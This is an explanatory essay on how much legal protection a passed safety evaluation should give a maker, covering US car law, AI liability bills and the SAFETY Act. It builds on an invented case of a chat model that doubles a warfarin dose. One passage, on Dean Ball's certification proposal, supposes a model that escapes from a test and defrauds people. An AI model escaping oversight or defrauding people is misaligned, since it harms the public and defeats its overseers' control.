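# Passed safety evaluations as liability shields: who answers when a tested product causes harm

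## What a passed test shows, and the ways it can protect a maker

Many products are released only after a safety evaluation, which is a test, audit or review meant to show whether they are safe enough. Cars go through crash and emissions tests, laboratories test electrical goods, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models test them before release. If a product passes and still hurts someone, its maker can show the result to a court, a regulator or the press, but people disagree about how much that result should count. This dispute is old for cars and machinery, and AI bills have revived it.

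In an invented case, a developer spends six weeks evaluating a new general-purpose chat model. The model refuses to help with weapons, its safeguards withstand attempts to break them, and it answers 2,000 medical questions about as well as a panel of doctors. An outside auditor confirms that the results meet the developer's published criteria. Five months after release, a retired man who takes the blood thinner warfarin is using the model to keep track of his tablets. Early in a three-week conversation, he types 2.5 milligrams for a tablet that contains 5. The model questions the figure once, then keeps using it, and from the second week on it tells him to take two tablets a day when he needs one. He bleeds internally and dies. The evaluation contained only single medical questions, and nobody had tested what the model does with a wrong number over hundreds of messages. His family sues, and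 the developer's lawyers produce the evaluation report.

### Who declares the pass

Testing a product is separate from vouching for it. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes testing as a way to gather information, which someone may then use to state that the product meets its requirements. A manufacturer that makes this statement about its own product is self-certifying. When a body independent of both maker and user makes it, this is third-party certification. According to the primer, third-party certification may deserve more confidence because the certifier has to be impartial and free of commercial pressure. According to slides from NIST, however, the independent body does have a financial interest in the assessment, though not in the sale.

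Carnahan and Phelps say that makers generally self-certify where a faulty product would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls work well. Yet the United States relies on self-certification for cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issues no approvals, according to its *OVSC Mission*. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and each year the agency buys some from dealers and pays independent laboratories to test them. The agency also warns manufacturers that its laboratory procedures can be less demanding than the standards, so a company that runs only those procedures cannot be sure that it complies.

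European countries use type approval, which a public authority must grant before vehicles are sold. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) defines it as the procedure by which an approval authority certifies that a type of vehicle satisfies the relevant requirements. A designated "technical service" can do the testing. Because only samples are tested, the manufacturer also needs controls to ensure that later vehicles match them. These controls are a precondition of any approval, according to *What is Vehicle Type Approval?* from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency. Regulatory responsibility stays with the manufacturer after certification. The EU regulation defines the manufacturer as the person responsible for all aspects of the approval and for the conformity of production, even if other firms did part of the design and construction.

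Under any of these arrangements, a pass covers only what the test covered. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot standard that covers the cord but not the heating element, so buyers cannot learn from it whether the pot is electrically safe. A product can also behave differently under test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did when their software detected an emissions test. The warfarin case is closer to the coffee pot, because the developer did not cheat and the results were accurate for the questions in the evaluation.

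### What an AI evaluation consists of

The leading AI developers mostly certify themselves, against criteria they wrote. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has the usual parts. Capability tests measure whether a model can do something dangerous, such as finding and exploiting unknown security flaws. The framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI commits not to deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Testers therefore also have to check the safeguards, for example by trying to talk the model out of its refusals. At Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, company leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

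An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* followed much the same order, with an assessment of capabilities and a decision, then an assessment of safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company had originally committed to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) provides for Risk Reports and external review. Since April 2026, a trust that helps govern the company has had the power to request such a review and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. This involves outsiders, but the company still drafts the policy they work under.

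"Passing" therefore means something looser here than it does for a car. A car that misses a mandatory standard cannot lawfully be sold, but a developer may still release an AI model that crosses a capability threshold if it adds stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and set out the safeguards for its release. So a developer that reports a pass may mean that the model cannot do the dangerous thing, or that it can but the company trusts its safeguards. The criteria can also change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had begun to revise its framework when Astra came near that threshold. Revision may well be sensible in a field that changes this fast, but a court would want to know which version the model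 passed and who wrote it.

These frameworks also concern disasters. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* maps the company's procedures onto Californian law for "catastrophic" risks and European law for "systemic" risks. A wrong dose of warfarin falls into neither category. The invented developer also tested its model's medical answers, but a firm could satisfy this kind of framework without doing so.

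### Liability, defect and blame

The family could sue for negligence, but they would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the death. The evaluation report matters here because it records some of the care the developer took. It could also hurt the developer. If an engineer had proposed three-week test conversations and a manager had dropped them to meet a release date, the family's lawyers would want the jury to read the report.

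Under strict liability, a maker can be liable however careful it was. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) quotes a Pennsylvania judgment that a maker may be liable "irrespective of fault". The claimant must still prove that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the harm. A manufacturing defect affects the occasional unit that was made incorrectly, while a design defect is present in every unit. If the model's tendency to keep a wrong number is a defect at all, it is a design defect.

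Courts often decide whether a design is defective by weighing risk against utility. According to Justia's summary of the Pennsylvania case *Sullivan v. Werner Co*, a product is defective if a reasonable person would conclude that the probability and seriousness of the harm outweigh the burden or cost of precautions. A passed test gives information about the probability of harm, but only for the conditions the testers tried. Texas also requires a safer alternative design that was feasible at the time and would not have substantially impaired the product's usefulness. The warfarin family might point to a version of the model that rechecks tablet strengths every few days.

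Whether such rules fit a chat model is unsettled. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, left most questions of AI liability to courts, agencies and legislatures. It quoted a commenter who found legal experts divided over how AI harms fit into product liability and related fields.

Legal liability determines who pays, which is a separate question from who is morally responsible. A firm can be held strictly liable without having done anything wrong, or behave badly and owe nothing because the claimant cannot prove causation or sued too late. Moral responsibility includes both blame for a harm that has happened and the duty to prevent the next one. Blame depends on what people at the developer knew, what they should have found out and what they could have done about it, and a serious evaluation may reduce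 it. A new duty to prevent further harm begins when the developer hears of the death, and an evaluation finished before release does not discharge it. The developer's staff must find out whether other users are getting doubled doses, and warn them or change the model.

### What a pass can be worth in court

Legal systems give a pass anything from no weight at all to complete protection. The possibilities form a ladder.

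| Worth of the pass | Effect in court | What it would mean for the warfarin family |
|---|---|---|
| Inadmissible | The jury never hears of it | They argue about the model's design alone |
| Evidence | The jury hears of it and decides its weight | They can reply that the tests were too narrow |
| Rebuttable presumption | The maker wins unless the claimant proves a stated ground for setting the pass aside | They must discredit the standard as well as the model |
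| Affirmative defence | The maker wins once it proves that it met the standard | They can dispute only whether the developer met it |
| Immunity | The law bars the claim | They get no trial of the design or of the tests |

Pennsylvania is among the states where meeting safety standards protects a maker least against strict liability claims. Michael Sullivan was badly injured when a mobile scaffold collapsed. He and his wife argued that a user could accidentally rotate the pins off the platform in normal use. The trial judge kept all evidence of industry and government standards from the jury, which awarded $2.5 million, and the state's supreme court upheld that exclusion in December 2023. As Justia summarises the reasoning, compliance bears on whether the manufacturer behaved reasonably, but the jury had to judge the scaffold itself. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's note *Pennsylvania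 Stays in a Minority of Two States*, only one other state bars such evidence, and DLA Piper points out that just three justices supported the opinion.

Elsewhere in the United States, the jury can usually hear that the product passed. Under federal law, car safety standards are minimums, and meeting them does not exempt a manufacturer from liability under common law, the law judges have made through their decisions. States may give makers more protection. Under a 2003 Texas statute, a maker whose design met mandatory federal standards is presumed not liable. According to the statute's text on FindLaw, the claimant can defeat that presumption by proving that the standards were inadequate to protect the public, or that the maker withheld or misrepresented relevant information.

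The Supreme Court of Texas showed how much meeting a federal standard can protect a maker in *American Honda Motor Co., Inc. v. Sarah Milburn* (2024). Milburn was riding in the third-row middle seat of a Honda minivan, where the belt hung from the ceiling and had a detachable anchor. The anchor was unlatched, so when she buckled the belt across her chest, her lap was left unbelted. The crash left her quadriplegic. Her lawyers had asked 53 people to fasten an unanchored belt in the same model, and 50 did it wrongly. The jury accepted that the belt met the federal standard, but found the standard inadequate and put 63% of the responsibility on Honda. The trial court awarded her just under $26 million, which the supreme court reduced to nothing. The majority held that NHTSA had considered the risk of misuse when it allowed detachable belts, and that Milburn's experts had criticised the belt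 without engaging with the agency's reasons. If proof of a bad design were also enough to discredit the standard, the presumption would protect nobody.

An earlier Texas case, *Kia Motors v. Ruiz*, reached the opposite result and is the better guide to the warfarin death. Kia's car had met the crash-test standard for air bags, but in a collision faulty wiring allegedly kept the air bag from deploying. The court refused Kia the presumption because the standard was based on the air bag deploying and did not address how often air bags fail to deploy. A pass protects a maker in Texas only if the standard governed the risk that caused the harm. The invented developer would not meet that condition. It would also fail an earlier requirement, because the statute grants the presumption only for compliance with federal standards, and the developer used its own criteria.

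Lawyers call any defence that the defendant must plead and prove an affirmative defence, and Texas courts treat even the presumption as one. On the ladder, the term means only a defence that survives whatever the claimant shows about the quality of the standard. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. Justice Devine, dissenting in Milburn's case at the Supreme Court of Texas, thought the majority had demanded so much of claimants that the "rebuttable" presumption was now in effect conclusive. The majority denied this and said that a claimant could still show that the agency had been wrong or that later evidence had made the standard out of date.

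Immunity, the top rung, stops a claim before anyone weighs the design. Pre-emption, where federal law displaces state law, can do the same for the claims it reaches. Honda also argued pre-emption, but the court did not need to decide that issue. A safe harbour, which promises protection to anyone who meets stated conditions, can sit on any of the upper rungs, depending on how the legislature words it.

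### Protection that no law grants

Even where a pass has no special legal standing, it may act as a de facto shield for the maker because of how people react to it. A lawyer who is paid only for winning may turn the warfarin family away after reading that an auditor approved the model. A regulator with a small staff may investigate an untested product first. Hospitals may buy the model and skip their own checks, and the public may be readier to call the death a freak accident. Some of this is reasonable, since a pass is some evidence of safety. It becomes a problem when people give the pass more weight than the test justifies, or when a company seeks the pass for this protection. The Future Society, a policy organisation, warned NTIA of "liability-washing", meaning commissioning external audits with the ulterior aim of escaping liability. NTIA also saw a benefit for claimants, because evaluation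 records can help them trace what went wrong, which is otherwise very hard with an AI system.

### Where the views part

People who have thought about what a pass should be worth fall roughly into four camps:

- A developer that passes a demanding evaluation should get legal protection in return, so that developers have a reason to submit to one.
- Courts should hear about the pass and weigh it with everything else, but it should never decide a case alone.
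- A developer should pay for the harm that its model causes whatever the model passed, because no one is better placed to find what the testers missed.
- Whoever pays, the people who chose to release the model cannot hand their moral responsibility over to a test.

Someone can hold the moral view along with any of the legal ones. The legal views exclude one another, and much of the disagreement between them is about facts.

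Whether a pass should protect the maker depends partly on how well test results predict behaviour in use. If they predict it closely, protecting those who pass will leave few victims without a remedy. It also depends on whether certifiers can stay honest when a pass is valuable, since legal protection would make it more valuable still. Other considerations are whether protected firms keep looking for dangers that the test leaves out, and whether the promise of protection brings in firms that would otherwise have tested less. Finally, learning that a product passed may make judges, jurors and the public less willing to blame its maker. If this effect is large, a rule that treats the pass only as evidence could protect developers nearly as well as a presumption does.

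## The case for protecting developers who pass

People who want the law to protect developers argue first that jurors judge a product from a single case, after the harm is known. In the warfarin case, the jurors would learn that a man died and that nobody had tested the model with a wrong number over a long conversation, and the missing test would look obvious. Before release, it was one of thousands of tests that the developer's staff could have run, and each would have taken time from the others. The jurors would also hear from one bereaved family and from none of the people whom the model had helped to take the right dose. Experts who write a standard in advance do not know which failure will occur, so they have to consider the risks together and weigh them against the harm from delay. Supporters could cite the Honda case, in which Texas jurors found the federal seat belt standard inadequate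 after considering one crash, although the agency had written it for every vehicle with such a belt.

Developers also want to know before release how much testing is enough. A developer may not learn whether its testing counted as reasonable care until a verdict years after release, and a second jury may disagree with the first about the same model. Senator Cynthia Lummis included this complaint in a federal bill, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act). One of the bill's findings is that unclear liability impedes the use of AI in professional services, though Lummis cited no evidence for this in the bill.

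The remaining argument concerns firms that can choose whether to test. An outside evaluation costs money, may delay a release and leaves records that a claimant's lawyers can use. A developer that expects nothing in return may test less, or write less down. Protection for passing would give it a reason to let outsiders examine its model, and they may find dangers that its own staff missed.

### Adequate testing and private certification

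In *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argued that product liability law can protect makers of adequately tested self-driving cars without any new immunity. The same software drives every car of a given model, and even a well-designed system will sometimes crash, so Geistfeld argued that courts should look at how the whole fleet drives, which testing before sale can measure. Under this approach, if adequate testing shows that the cars drive safely enough and the maker warns buyers about the remaining risk, the maker has met its duty, and someone hurt while the software was working as intended has no product liability claim against it. The maker would still be liable for malfunctions, including those caused by coding errors or hackers. Geistfeld wanted federal regulators to set the testing requirement so that makers would face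 the same rule in every state.

Much depends on what counts as "adequate". A regulator can set a safety standard for self-driving cars by comparing their crash rates with those of human drivers. Nobody has a comparable figure for a chat model that people consult about medication, tax and grief. The hypothetical developer would probably fail Geistfeld's condition anyway, because its evaluation included no long conversations, which are a normal way to use such a model.

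In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) proposed optional certification for companies that build the most advanced AI models. Government would license several private bodies to write safety standards and certify developers that meet them. A certified developer would undergo regular audits, and in return nobody could sue it when a customer misused its model to harm someone. Ball compared this with the telephone system, where a fraudster's victims have no claim against the phone company. Ball thought a single government regulator would struggle to keep up with the technology and would attract lobbying from every industry that AI threatens.

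Summaries of Ball's proposal tend to omit the limits on its protection. A developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent would not be protected. A developer whose model escaped from a test and began defrauding people would not be protected either, because no customer would have misused it. Ball also suggested that legislators could weaken or remove the protection above some level of damage, such as $500 million. If the government withdrew a certifier's licence, all of the certifier's clients would lose their protection, which gives developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers. It might also make officials slow to act, since they would be punishing careful clients along with careless ones. The plan probably would not cover the warfarin death, because the man mistyped a number while using the model as its makers expected, although the developer's lawyers might well call that misuse.

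### Conditions for protection

Legislators have written these arguments into bills whose terms differ widely. California's SB 813 appears twice in the table because it changed so much before it became law.

| Bill | Condition | Harms covered | Exceptions | Worth in court | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, as introduced | Certificate from a private body that the state designates | Injury and property damage from AI | Intentional misconduct | Affirmative defence | Amended in 2025 |
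| California SB 813, as enacted | Audit to a standard identified under the law | Any harm from AI | None, since it bars no claim | Evidence | Law since September 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Published safety protocol and report | Catastrophes only | Intent or recklessness | Bar on liability | Back in the Assignments Committee, May 2026 |
| Federal RISE Act | Published technical documents and guidance for professionals | Errors when a licensed professional uses AI for a client | Recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud, late updates | Immunity, overriding state law | Introduced in 2025 |
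| Maryland HB 712 | Documented testing, mitigation and disclosure | Physical, financial, emotional and other harm | Claims under other product liability law | Rebuttable presumption | Introduced in February 2026 |

Only the first version of SB 813 made protection depend on a pass from someone other than the developer. Even in that version, the certifier had to confirm that the developer had taken "heightened care" and followed best practice, which is a broader requirement than achieving a test score.

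Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), a developer qualifies for protection by publishing two documents. One is a protocol summarising how it tests for catastrophic risks, which it must have followed before release. The other is a report summarising the results. No result disqualifies the developer. It could report that its model had crossed one of its own danger thresholds, release it and keep the protection, as long as it had followed its protocol and no court found it reckless. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements for AI, or by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate its models. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), a letter to California's governor, OpenAI had already suggested counting such frameworks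 towards state compliance.

The RISE Act also rewards publication. A developer must release a model card and a model specification. The card describes the model's training data, evaluation methods, performance and limitations, and the specification contains the instructions that shape its behaviour. The card must be at least as rigorous as those of other companies in the industry, so a weak card is enough if the rest of the industry's cards are weak too. The bill sets no minimum level of performance.

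The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 712* (2026) comes closer to requiring a test. The developer must have tested, evaluated and audited its product in line with "industry best practices" and kept records, but the bill doesn't specify a result the product has to achieve. The developer must also have reduced foreseeable risks "to the extent possible" and disclosed them, with further duties if children are likely to use the product.

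The argument about experts and juries supports the original SB 813 much better than it supports the other bills, because it depends on someone with expertise having judged the product safe enough. Publication helps doctors and outside researchers, but a developer can publish an accurate account of weak testing.

### Who would lose a claim

SB 3444 would not block the warfarin family's claim, because it applies only to "critical harm". Critical harm means death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from conduct by the model that occurs without meaningful human intervention and would be a crime if a person did it.

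The family would keep their right to sue under the RISE Act too, because the dead man was using the model for himself. If his pharmacist had used it to work out the dose, the developer could be immune. The family could then sue only the pharmacist, who had no way to know how the model behaves in its third week of conversation. Lummis's bill defines an error to include false output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm, so the immunity extends to ordinary carelessness. Supporters can answer that professionals are trained to check a model's output, and that the bill gives them the information to do it. The developer must describe known ways the product fails, and update its documents within 30 days of discovering a serious new one. If it misses that deadline and the delay causes further harm, it loses immunity for that harm. This rule fits the duty that begins when a developer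 hears of a death. But it requires only a warning, so a developer could keep its immunity without fixing the model.

Maryland's bill would give the family a new claim but make it hard to win. They would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, that it knew or should have known of the defect, and that a practical alternative design existed. If the developer met the bill's conditions, the court would also presume that the product was not defective. But to meet them, the developer would have to show that it had reduced foreseeable risks as far as possible, which is largely what the trial would be about anyway. So the presumption would give developers less certainty than it seems to. The family could also avoid it by bringing a different product liability claim, since the bill preserves those claims and the presumption would apply only to claims under the bill.

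### How California's bill lost its shield

SB 813 began close to Ball's plan, and its sponsor was Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow. The state's Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and a model's certificate would have been a defence to any claim for injury or property damage unless the misconduct was intentional. This protection was much broader than the one Ball had proposed, which covered only misuse by customers and excluded gross negligence.

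*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis for the bill's first hearing, objected to nearly every part of this. It gave the hypothetical example of a company that buys certified software for a fleet of self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. A car then kills a pedestrian. As the staff read the bill, the family could not hold either the company or the developer liable, and the only penalty would be that the certifier might lose its designation. Companies using certified AI would have a reason not to look for dangers, because a danger they did not know about could not make their conduct intentional. The staff predicted that developers would have little financial reason to do more than the certificate required, although whether protected firms actually take less care is an empirical question.

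They also doubted the certifiers, because private bodies that compete for clients may lower their standards to attract them. Each certifier would have audited its own independence, and the Attorney General could not have changed a certifier's plan. Fathom told the committee that only a handful of organisations had the expertise to qualify and that it was one of them. Fathom stood to gain from a law that made certificates valuable, though its argument may still be sound.

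The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent claimants, made a simpler objection. They argued that courts can already treat meeting a good standard as a sign of reasonable care, and that injured people should not lose their claims because a standard turns out to be poor. Supporters answer that a developer still cannot know in advance how a jury will judge the standard. The two sides then disagree about who should bear that uncertainty, the developer or the people its product may injure.

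Technology trade groups also opposed the bill, although it offered their members near-immunity. The California Chamber of Commerce found terms such as "heightened care" too vague and thought the Attorney General's office lacked the technical expertise. TechNet, another trade group, preferred to build on established standards bodies and worried that the bill shut industry out. Their opposition weakens the argument that protection encourages firms to take part, because firms may not seek protection if they distrust the people who grant it.

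The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version of the bill in which its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care, and to require rules on certifiers' conflicts of interest. The presumption protected only developers, so it would not have covered the careless fleet owner. It was also weak, because a claimant could overcome it with any admissible evidence the court found contrary to it. The warfarin family might have needed only the record of a manager dropping the long test conversations. Because the presumption concerned only care, it would not have defeated a strict liability claim.

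By January 2026 the bill no longer contained the presumption either. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), TechNet complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives". That gives the reward argument some support, though TechNet had also opposed the bill when it contained a large incentive. The same document repeats an earlier official estimate that the presumption could have encouraged more lawsuits and more complex ones, whereas supporters expect protection to make the law more predictable.

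Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 in September 2026. The text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) makes an audit to a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim about harm from AI, which is nearly what the Consumer Attorneys had asked for. The state will designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), which may charge market rates but may not accept payment that depends on their findings. According to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the scheme is voluntary and the law takes effect on 1 January. The agency in charge has until 2028 to settle the criteria for IVOs, so it may be some time before a court considers one of their audits.

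### Illinois and the choice to make audits compulsory

The fight over SB 3444 was more public because two leading developers took opposite sides. Munis (2026) reported in April, in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, that OpenAI backed the bill. Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and supported SB 3261 instead. That bill would have required developers to publish public safety and child protection plans, and made them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

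Two law professors told Munis that SB 3444 demanded too little. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that the law typically does not ask whether the defendant was at fault when an activity is highly dangerous, so requiring claimants to prove intent or recklessness set the bar very low. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a weak requirement. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) quotes a critic named Wisor, who cited a poll in which 90% of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. As Wisor described it, the poll question mentioned no conditions for the exemption, so the result is better evidence of general public opinion than of opinion on this bill.

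The best defence of SB 3444 is that a terrorist attack with a biological weapon could produce claims large enough to bankrupt even a careful developer, and fear of this might keep useful models off the market. But Ball, who shared the worry about misuse, thought legislators might reduce the protection for the largest harms, which are the only harms for which SB 3444 would have protected developers.

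In May, OpenAI withdrew its support for the bill's central clause, the safe harbour. Miller (2026), in *It's just a bill*, reproduced a report that OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer had told the Illinois Senate in writing that the company did not support the clause. Niedermeyer said that OpenAI had testified for the bill because it would help to harmonise safety rules, and had not mentioned liability. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the text. The bill as introduced requires developers to publish a protocol and a report only as conditions of the protection, so removing the safe harbour would leave almost nothing in the bill. On 22 May the Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

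OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315, which began as SB 3261. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it is the first state AI law to require independent audits of whether large developers comply with it.

The outcome in Illinois weakens the case for a reward, since legislators do not need to reward testing that they can make compulsory. A coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute had made this point against SB 813. Supporters of a reward can reply that compulsory audits need settled standards and enough competent auditors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a letter in which trade groups described the supply of AI auditing as "virtually non-existent". The same analysis describes a federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would require large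 developers to retain a licensed IVO twice a year. If such laws spread, the case for a reward will apply mainly to smaller developers and to tests beyond the compulsory ones.

### Certification under the SAFETY Act

The United States has offered one industry this kind of bargain since 2002. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, companies that made security products feared that a single attack could bring claims larger than the company itself. Congress responded with the SAFETY Act. It allows a seller to submit an anti-terrorism technology, which can be a service such as guarding, to the Department of Homeland Security. There are two levels of approval:

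- **Designation** limits what the seller can owe after an act of terrorism to the insurance that the department makes it carry. It also rules out punitive damages.
- **Certification** adds a presumption that the seller has the government contractor defence, which defeats the claim. Claimants can overcome it only by showing fraud or wilful misconduct in what the seller told the department.

Before it certifies a product, the department has to review the design and conclude that the product will perform as intended, meets the seller's specifications and is safe to use. A seller therefore has to do more to earn this protection than an AI developer would under SB 3444 or the RISE Act. The protection is also harder to defeat than the Texas presumption, because a seller whose application was thorough and honest keeps it even if the department's review missed something.

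The best-known attempt to use the SAFETY Act came from a company that had not gone through the review itself. On 1 October 2017, a gunman in the Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas fired on a music festival across the road and killed 58 people, and others later died of their injuries. MGM Resorts owned the hotel and the festival ground. It had hired Contemporary Services Corporation, whose security services were certified under the Act, to work at the festival. In 2018 MGM sued more than 1,000 victims, asking federal courts to declare that the Act barred their claims. It argued that the Act protects a certified seller's customers as well as the seller.

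MGM faced two difficulties. The Act applies only to terrorism, and the department had not determined that the shooting was a terrorist act. The victims also blamed security at the hotel, where the gunman had brought in his weapons, but the certification belonged to the firm guarding the festival. As with Kia's air bags, the court would have had to decide whether the approval covered the failure that caused the harm. It never ruled on that question because MGM agreed in 2019 to settle for up to $800 million, most of it from insurers.

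## The case for treating a pass as evidence and no more

Most American courts give makers far less protection for passing a safety test than the SAFETY Act does. Jurors may hear that a product met a standard, but they can still find it unsafe or its maker careless. Breaking a mandatory standard has a much stronger effect and often establishes fault or defect by itself. Supporters of this rule think standards are good at identifying unacceptable products but much worse at identifying safe ones.

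The American Law Institute, an organisation of lawyers, judges and scholars, included the rule in section 4 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law that courts can choose to follow. Mundy (2023) quoted section 4 in *Sullivan v. Werner Company*, the lead opinion in the Pennsylvania scaffold case, but declined to adopt it. Under section 4, a product that breaches a safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks that the statute or regulation addresses. If the product complies, the court should consider that when assessing the same risks, but compliance "does not preclude as a matter of law a finding of product defect". Section 4 covers only statutes and regulations. The warfarin developer wrote its own criteria, so section 4 would give its pass no special status, though a court could still admit the evaluation report as evidence of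 care.

### Why a standard may ask too little

In *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, Geistfeld (2014) traced the rule to an 1892 US Supreme Court decision. A railway had taken the precautions that a statute required at a crossing, and argued that this defeated a negligence claim. The Court disagreed, because neither legislators nor railway commissioners could decide in advance how much care every crossing would need. Legislators who write one rule for thousands of crossings tend to set a minimum. A statute might require only a sign at each crossing, for example, even though one hidden behind a bend also needs a gate.

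Standards can also fall behind technology. In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Forecasts had helped persuade the masters of four other tows to shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. The *Montrose* and the *Hooper* missed the radio forecasts because their only receivers belonged to the crew and did not work. Few companies supplied their tugs with radios, so the owner could argue that it had been no more careless than its competitors. According to the abridged opinion in Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, a page for economics students, the appeal court accepted in 1932 that common practice is usually reasonable. But it held the tugs liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device and that "courts must in the end say what is required".

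*The T.J. Hooper* concerned an industry's habits, so it has little bearing on a crash test that a public agency wrote. It applies more directly to AI, where companies largely write their own criteria. Maryland's bill and the RISE Act would both measure a developer partly against the rest of its industry. A court that followed *The T.J. Hooper* would not excuse the warfarin developer merely because no other company had tested three-week conversations.

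### When a regulator has already answered the question

By the 1980s, critics were complaining that under the usual rule, courts relied on regulators' expertise when a maker broke a standard but gave it little weight when a maker complied. In 1991, a study for the American Law Institute recommended a broader compliance defence, partly because jurors see only one accident. Geistfeld, who later proposed the liability rule for adequately tested self-driving cars, replied that courts could respect regulators equally in both situations and still reach different results.

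Under the risk-utility test, a maker should take a precaution if B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a regulator of medical chat models considers only single questions. It requires developers to check answers against a drug database, which costs $1 million and prevents $2 million of expected harm. It does not require them to recheck tablet strengths, because that would cost $3 million and prevent only $500,000 of harm from single questions. But rechecking would also prevent $4 million of harm in long conversations.

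A developer that skipped the database check would be at fault even if the omission led to harm in a long conversation. The check was already worth doing, and any further harm it prevents is another reason to do it. An Alaskan court reached a similar result in 1983. It let a man injured by a tank at a private workplace rely on the manufacturer's breach of a rule for places of public assembly.

A developer that did run the database check could still lose. A court could accept all of the regulator's figures and conclude that the developer should also have rechecked tablet strengths, because $3 million is less than $4.5 million. The regulator was right about single questions but had not considered the hazard in the lawsuit.

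If a regulator examined every relevant risk and rejected the claimant's proposed precaution as too costly, the claim contradicts the regulator's conclusion. Geistfeld argued that the court should then treat compliance as a complete defence. The American Law Institute's commentary on section 4 is more cautious. It allows, but does not require, a court to treat compliance as conclusive if the standard is recent, addresses the very issue in the case and came from a full, fair and thorough process.

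Even on Geistfeld's view, this protection can expire. Engineers may develop a new precaution, an old one may become cheaper, or people may discover a danger that the agency did not know about. With AI models, any of these could happen within months of a standard's adoption.

Geistfeld would also require the manufacturer to prove that the regulator had settled the whole question, because regulators usually cannot settle it. The main example was the US Food and Drug Administration, whose rules cover about $1 trillion of consumer products. In 2007, a subcommittee on the agency's scientific work reported that the agency had "serious scientific deficiencies". One agency's problems are limited evidence about regulators in general. Geistfeld accepted that if standards usually did settle the whole question, courts should presume that a given standard had done so unless shown otherwise.

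This argument gives little support to a developer that holds a private certificate. Courts defer to legislatures and agencies partly out of respect for other branches of government, and that reason does not apply to an auditor the developer hired. The auditor's expertise may still make the certificate persuasive, but a court can account for that by treating the certificate as evidence.

### Two departures from the rule

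Pennsylvania courts give a pass less weight than section 4 would, because they want jurors to judge the product and not its maker's conduct. Mundy added that if jurors heard about a standard, the parties would also have to argue about its quality. Mundy distinguished the pass from the facts behind it. The scaffold's maker could not tell jurors that it had met a standard, but it could presumably show them how the pins worked and how much weight the platform held. Similarly, the warfarin developer might still be able to describe how its model answered the 2,000 questions, even if it had to leave out the auditor's certificate.

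During deliberations, the jurors in the scaffold case asked whether the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, inspects every product that goes on sale. The judge told them not to consider OSHA at all. When they asked to examine a scaffold, defence lawyers covered its certification stickers. The defendants argued that such secrecy forces jurors to rely on paid experts or to guess. The jurors' question gives both sides some support. They plainly thought official approval mattered, but they may also have assumed the stickers meant the product had been inspected, when OSHA's standards mainly govern how employers and workers behave. The ruling does not extend to negligence cases, in which the jury must judge the maker's conduct, because Michael Sullivan had dropped his negligence claim.

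Texas legislators, by contrast, passed the 2003 presumption (section 82.008) after finding that makers were losing cases over products that met every applicable federal standard. In Geistfeld's terms, the statute reverses the burden of proof. The claimant has to show that the standard was inadequate, whereas usually the maker has to show that it was complete.

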